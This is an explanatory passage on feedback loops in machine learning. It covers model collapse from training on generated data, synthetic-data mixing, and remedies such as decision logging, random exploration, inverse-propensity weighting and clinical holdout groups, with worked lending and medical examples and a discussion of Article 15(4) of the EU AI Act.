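The simplest case can be worked out exactly. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with variance σ², such as people's heights. The first "model" is a normal distribution fitted to n real measurements. The second is fitted to n random draws from the first, the third to n draws from the second, and so on. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. These are the sample's own mean x̄ and the average squared distance from it:

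v = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The sample mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean μ does, so this average comes out slightly too small. To see by how much, rewrite it as

v = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

The first term averages σ². The second averages σ²/n, the usual squared error of a sample mean. The expected variance of the fitted model is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). The next model starts from that smaller variance and loses the same proportion again, so after t generations the expected variance is

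σ² · (1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With n = 100, the variance shrinks by 1% each generation, and after 100 generations 37% of it remains (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). The mean also shifts, because each generation inherits the last one's error in x̄. The expected squared shift equals the variance lost, which is 63% of σ² after 100 generations. The last model's distribution is therefore too narrow and centered in the wrong place.

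The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance, which is below the average because a few runs that keep much more pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the bias in each step and keep the average at 100%, but the median run would still fall to about 36%. It would fall because random errors in the variance multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%.

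Rare things disappear first. Suppose a dialect word occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and each model learns word frequencies from 500 sentences generated by the previous model. The first sample has a 61% chance of not containing the word. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies will never produce it, and neither will its successors.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration with real generative models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors on real text. They increasingly produced sentences to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation,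 a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

### Keeping the original data

In the heights example, every generation throws away all earlier data. Suppose that the developer keeps it instead, adds 100 draws from each new model, and fits the next model to everything collected so far. A new batch then makes up a smaller and smaller part of the whole, so it can do less and less damage. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in the first generation, 1 − 1/(4n) in the second, 1 − 1/(9n) in the third, and in general by

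1 − 1/(n·k²)

in generation k. The losses add up to a finite total, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With n = 100, the variance never falls below 98.4% of its original value on average, although the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

A supply of new real data also prevents collapse. If 10 of the 100 measurements in each generation are new and real and the rest come from the previous model, the expected variance settles at about 95%:

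| What each model after the first trains on | Variance left after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 draws from the previous model | 37% | 0% |
| 90 draws from the previous model, 10 new real measurements | 95% | 95% |
| All earlier data plus 100 draws from the previous model | 98.4% | 98.4% |

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues made this reply to the collapse argument. They proved that for linear regression, the error on real data grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first model, the same factor as above. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models trained on short stories and with models that generate molecules or images.

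The two papers' results agree more than their titles suggest. In another version of their experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in the training set, and the models deteriorated only slightly.

A drawback of accumulating data is that the training set grows with every generation. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues also tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random subset of fixed size. Performance on real data then worsened gradually instead of explosively.

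### Mixed and filtered data

Generated data can do harm even when variety doesn't collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, proves for a regression problem that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. To see why in a simpler case, suppose a developer estimates a mean from data with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the data come from a model whose mean is off by 0.5. The estimate will be off by 0.005 on average, however much data the developer collects in the same proportions. Beyond about 40,000 examples, the random error is typically smaller than this, so more data brings little benefit.

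Nothing in that example loses variety from one generation to the next, yet it goes by the same name. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues complain in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers use eight different definitions, some of which conflict. By one definition a model has collapsed if its error grows without limit, and by another if it is merely worse than a model trained on real data alone. The accumulation result rules out the first under its assumptions but is compatible with the second. (Several of the same researchers wrote this paper and the two on accumulating data, so the three are not independent judgements.)

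Developers also filter generated data before training on it, which can help or hurt. Suppose a score ranks the draws in the heights example by height, and the developer keeps the top half each round. One round raises the mean by 0.8 standard deviations and removes 64% of the variance, about as much as 100 generations of unfiltered sampling with n = 100. If the developer wants greater heights, the model has improved, but its output is much less varied. If the score is only a proxy for quality, the model drifts towards whatever scores well.

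A filter can add information from outside the loop, for example by running generated computer code and discarding programs that fail. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression. In that setting, retraining on data that a verifier has approved can improve a model at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's estimate of the correct parameters. If the verifier is imperfect, the early gains level off and may reverse, and generating more data will not correct the verifier's mistakes.

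### Which assumptions fit current practice

The pessimistic results assume that each model trains mostly on the previous model's output rather than the original data. This poorly describes how companies train large language models, since they have no reason to delete text collected before generative models became common, and people continue to write. Assuming that new data is added to the old is closer to practice, but still not exact. Developers with limited computing budgets train on a selection of the available data, as in the experiment with fixed subsets, and newly collected web pages contain unlabelled generated text.

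Much of the synthetic data in use also differs from free-running output. A developer may ask a model to rephrase an existing web page, which keeps the content tied to something a person wrote. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of synthetic and natural text in more than 1,000 trained models. With enough data, training on one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on natural text alone. Training only on textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text. These experiments are good evidence about what helps the next model, but they cover a single round of generation and so are weak evidence about the effects of many rounds.

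The case for accumulation depends on old data staying available and new human data staying independent of the models. The face experiment gives some reason to doubt that new human data will stay independent. By the last block, the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer had moved most of the way from an even split to the network's 65%. A developer who collected those answers as new human data would have got back part of the network's bias, with no record of its source.

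## How feedback loops can be measured and limited

A developer who records which answers people gave after working with a biased network can leave those answers out of the next training set. Good records are therefore the easiest defence against a feedback loop. But developers can rarely tell from records what a model's decisions changed, so most other methods also involve making some decisions without the model.

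### Logging each decision

A useful log stores each case's features at the time of the decision, the model version, the prediction, the decision, and whether a person overrode the model. The developer can then tell which outcomes followed which model, and can identify the records that predate the first model. Keeping the original data also limits collapse in generative models. The main drawback is that the developer holds more personal data for longer.

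In the example of Ashby and Barton, even a log would not show whether the town or the interest rate caused the extra defaults, because everyone in Barton paid the high rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves more generally that when a fixed rule turns features into predictions, even a complete log usually isn't enough to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features.

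They also identify three situations in which the log is enough:

- The predictions contain some randomness.
- The prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise does, as can happen when a model has far more parameters than it needs.
- The predictions come in steps. If a lender rounds to the nearest 10%, borrowers at 14.9% and 15.1% are almost identical but receive predictions of 10% and 20%.

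In these situations, a developer can train a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the logged predictions. The developer can then replace the logged predictions with those of a proposed model to forecast the outcomes if that model were used. The method assumes that predictions change outcomes but not who applies or the applicants' features.

Randomness is the easiest of the three to arrange. Suppose the lender offers the standard rate to a random 5% of borrowers in Barton and the high rate to the rest. Out of 10,000 loans, about 50 of the 500 at the standard rate default (10%), compared with 1,900 of the 9,500 at the high rate (20%). Since both groups live in Barton and were chosen at random, the difference comes from the interest rate rather than the town.

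### Random exploration

Refused applicants are harder to learn about. For example, the lender that predicted a 20% default risk for florists never corrected its prediction, although their true risk was 10%. Under random exploration, it would approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose a lender earns €150 on each repaid loan and loses €850 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 15%. Each year 1,000 florists apply, and the lender approves 5% of them at random. About five of these 50 borrowers default. This casts doubt on the predicted default risk of 20%, and four years of such loans would almost certainly disprove it.

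If the model had been right, the 50 loans would have lost an average of €50 each, or €2,500 a year. In fact, the loans earn €50 each, so the lender has been giving up €50,000 a year by refusing all 1,000 florists. This calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers who default, who end up with a debt and a worse credit record.

Estimating the missing outcomes is cheaper. In reject inference, a lender predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid and adds some of these predictions to its training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this type and found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve credit scoring. Correcting the model's evaluation for the missing applicants was more promising. Their results suggest that using a Bayesian version of this correction to decide how many applicants to accept could raise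 profit by about 8%. Both approaches depend on assumptions about refused applicants that a lender can test only by giving some of them loans.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

Exploration changes the mix of cases in the record, so the lender can't simply average them. Suppose it approves all 500 applicants with high credit scores and gives each of 500 applicants with low scores a 10% chance of approval. If everyone received a loan, 20 high scorers and 120 low scorers would default, or 14% of all applicants. But the record contains about 550 loans and 32 defaults, a rate of 5.8%.

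Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by counting each recorded case 1/p times. Here p is the case's propensity, the probability that the lender approved it under the rule in force. If yᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, the estimated default rate among all N applicants is

(1/N) · Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the approved applicants.

In the example, this gives (20/1 + 12/0.1) / 1,000 = 14%. The estimate is correct on average because an applicant with propensity p enters the record with probability p and then counts 1/p times. A developer can apply the same weights to the training loss. Weighting is also an alternative to discarding police records from heavily patrolled areas.

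The drawback is that small propensities make the estimate unreliable. Each low scorer who would default adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the sum. With 120 such people, the standard error depends on p as follows:

| Chance of approval for low scorers | Low scorers approved | Weight of each | Standard error of the 14% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 2 | 1.1 points |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 3.3 points |
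| 1% | 5 | 100 | 10.9 points |

At 1%, the lender makes about five loans to low scorers, and each default among them raises the estimate by ten percentage points. Developers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but this biases the estimate. A cap of 20 would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points but lower the average estimate to 4.4%.

The method fails when the propensity is zero, because weighting cannot make up for cases that the lender never sees. None of the 120 defaults can enter the record, so the estimate is 2% however many people apply.

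The lender also has to know the propensities. In an earlier example, a loan officer approved the 100 of 500 low scorers who could show a work contract, without recording the contract. Someone who looked only at the file would estimate a propensity of 20% for all 500 and give each loan a weight of 5. The weighted default rate would be 10%, although 34% of the 500 would have defaulted if approved. The real propensities were 100% for applicants with a contract and zero for the others. Setting the propensities in advance and logging them is therefore much safer than estimating them afterwards.

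### Holdout groups

A holdout group consists of people whose cases are decided without the model. It differs from held-out test data, which can come entirely from cases the model influenced. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for medical risk scores. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors can use the score to decide who should take it. If developers retrain the score on the resulting records, it will underestimate the risk for the women aspirin protected.

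The procedure is simple:

1. Shortly before an update, choose n patients at random and give their doctors no score for them. The doctors treat them according to usual practice.
2. Use the current score for everyone else.
3. Train the next version only on the n patients without a score.

Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, since their low scores are usually why doctors did not treat them.

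A random holdout also measures the effect of the loop directly. Suppose 8% of 1,000 women without a score develop pre-eclampsia, and 5% of 9,000 women with one do. The difference of three percentage points (standard error 0.9) is the combined effect of the score and everything doctors did because of it. In the radiotherapy example, survival would have been 50% in a holdout group while it fell to 40% among the other patients, so the hospital would have seen the harm even though the model's AUC rose.

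A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for a population of N as

k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from n training cases. For illustration, suppose that 100,000 people are eligible, that having no score causes two extra cases of illness per 100 people compared with a perfect score, and that k₂(n) is 0.8/n:

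| Size of holdout group | Extra cases in the holdout group | Extra cases among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 159 | 169 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 39 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 7 | 207 |

The best size here is about 2,000, or 2% of the population. Under the same assumptions, it grows with the square root of N, so for 10 million people it would be 20,000, or 0.2%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with suitable holdout sizes and update times, total cost grows no faster than about N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If developers never update the score, or retrain it on everyone, the cost grows at least in proportion to N. A population 1,000 times as large would have at least 1,000 times the cost, instead of about 100 times. The proof assumes that the true risks drift over time, that a more accurate score leads to better care, and that care for the holdout group doesn't change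 because the score exists. The last assumption could fail if doctors who see scores every day learn what raises them and apply this knowledge to patients without scores.

### Defining the target

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues aim to predict the risk a patient would face under usual care if doctors had no score. A retrained model may instead settle on a performatively stable score, which can be misleading. In their example, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. A stable score might be 30%, because doctors who see it give a milder treatment that results in a 30% risk. The score is correct, but it doesn't show doctors how much the patient needs treatment.

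A holdout group shows risk under usual care, which is not the same as risk if untreated. It would not have fixed the pneumonia model, for example, because doctors would have sent asthmatic patients to intensive care even without a score.

A developer can sometimes use old records to estimate patients' risk without treatment. The method, inverse-propensity weighting, weights each untreated patient by the inverse of the probability that a similar patient would go untreated. It requires a precise definition of "untreated", since a patient outside intensive care may still receive antibiotics. The records must also contain every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the developer can't confirm this from the data. Every type of patient must also have had some chance of going untreated. If every asthmatic patient received intensive care, the developer can't use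 this method to estimate their risk without it.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, doubt that hospitals can meet these requirements at present. They argue that no area of health care records all the necessary treatments and causal factors. Even a complete record of treatments would not show how far a score influenced a doctor who also examined the patient. This is their main reason for considering holdout groups despite the ethical problems.

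### Objections to randomising

Random decisions can harm the people they affect. A lender can explore without refusing anyone at random, because it already sees whether the people it approves repay. It can instead approve a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse, although some of them will default.

A medical holdout group is harder to justify because it withholds something that may help patients. Researchers usually justify randomised trials by equipoise, meaning that doctors don't know which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that this justification mostly fails for holdout groups, because a hospital has no reason to use a score unless it is useful, and once the score has proved useful there is no equipoise. Equipoise is plausible only when a hospital first introduces a score.

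Their reply is that never updating a score, or retraining it on its own effects, also harms patients. Patients in the holdout group can still receive any treatment their doctor recommends. How much they lose depends on the score, as two examples show:

- SPARRA predicts a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. General practitioners receive the scores monthly and weigh them with much other information. Withholding a score is unlikely to cause immediate harm, so Chislett and colleagues think a holdout group could be acceptable.
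- The Epic Sepsis Model updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. A missed alert could be fatal, and the patients are too ill to consent freely. Chislett and colleagues reject a holdout group here, even with consent.

The second judgement assumes that the alerts help. If nobody has shown that they do, a hospital introducing them would have good reason to run a randomised trial.

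Asking for volunteers lets patients choose whether to take part but makes the group unrepresentative, so the next model may be less accurate for people who rarely volunteer. Randomising whole hospitals or districts gives patients in the same place the same care and can prevent doctors who use the score from treating holdout patients. But care then depends on where a patient lives, and a few districts may not represent the whole population.

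Randomising only near the decision threshold can reduce the harm. The lender that breaks even at a 15% default risk could randomise among applicants with predicted risks between 13% and 17%. If those predictions are right, either decision costs it at most €20 on average. Similarly, a hospital could randomise patients whose doctors are unsure about treatment. But this method reveals little about large errors far from the threshold. It would never have corrected the mistake about florists, whose predicted risk of 20% lies outside the lender's range.

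Another option is to stagger the rollout. In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals or practices start using a model in random order until all of them have it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial of this type that studied the introduction of a model for predicting emergency admissions. The design suits a first evaluation well, but once the last practice has joined, there is no comparison group for later updates.

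### Simulation before deployment

Developers can also look for harmful loops before a system affects anyone. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that simulates a system and its surroundings together. Developers list the design choices, such as the type of model, and the uncertain facts about the world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. They also choose a measure of unfairness and supply rules for how decisions change the population.

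FairSense simulates each combination of settings step by step, so that each round of decisions changes the data for the next. It repeats every simulation until the average result is stable. If F(s) is the unfairness at step s, the main measure is the largest increase from the start:

max F(s) − F(s₁).

FairSense then fits a regression to find how much of the variation in this measure each setting explains. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, it can simulate a selection that contains every pair of settings at least once. Ten settings with two options each have 1,024 combinations, but simulating 12 of them is enough.

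The researchers applied FairSense to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing:

| Case | Simulated runs | Average change in unfairness | Setting that explained most variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants | 6,844 | Rose by 3.2% | Lending policy (77%) |
| Opioids: gap in average risk scores between men and women | 1,780 | From 0.25% to 2.9% | Type of model (97%) |
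| Policing: differences in predicted hotspots between districts | 2,304 | From 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crime discovered outside hotspots (69%) |

In the lending case, maximising the bank's profit led to less long-term unfairness than approving equal shares of creditworthy applicants in both groups. A fairness rule can backfire if it leads to more loans that people can't repay, because defaults lower their credit scores and make later refusals more likely. In the policing case, discovering more crime outside the predicted hotspots reduced unfairness, but the fairest settings also led to fewer discovered crimes overall.

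These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose. They varied the discovery rate from 20% to 50% outside hotspots, but only from 80% to 100% inside them. A narrower range for the rate outside hotspots would have reduced its share of the variation. The researchers didn't compare the simulations with real systems. They note that the lending and policing results agree with earlier theoretical work, but that work makes similar assumptions about how the loops operate. FairSense is therefore more useful for deciding what to monitor than for forecasting how unfair a system will become.

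### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) will soon require developers to address feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

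The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the law firm Garrigues gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

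Article 15(4) leaves several important terms open, including whether a system "continues to learn" if the developer freezes each version and replaces it with a retrained one every few months. Such a system can have the same loop as one that updates itself daily. Even a model that never changes can create a loop, as when refused applicants apply elsewhere and the extra credit checks lower their scores.

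The article also sets no threshold for "as far as possible" and doesn't require any particular measurement, such as a holdout group or random exploration. In 2022, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had asked legislators to make regular assessments mandatory for high-risk algorithms. The Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes monitoring after sale as key to addressing risks from systems that keep learning. Further guidance may make the duty more specific. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists forthcoming European Commission guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on risk and quality management.

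"Biased" is the hardest term in Article 15(4) to apply. The lender whose retraining doubled the default rate ended up with a calibrated model, so comparing its predictions with outcomes would reveal no bias. Comparing its borrowers with a holdout group charged the lowest interest rate would show that half of the defaults were avoidable. The article does not specify which comparison a developer has to make.
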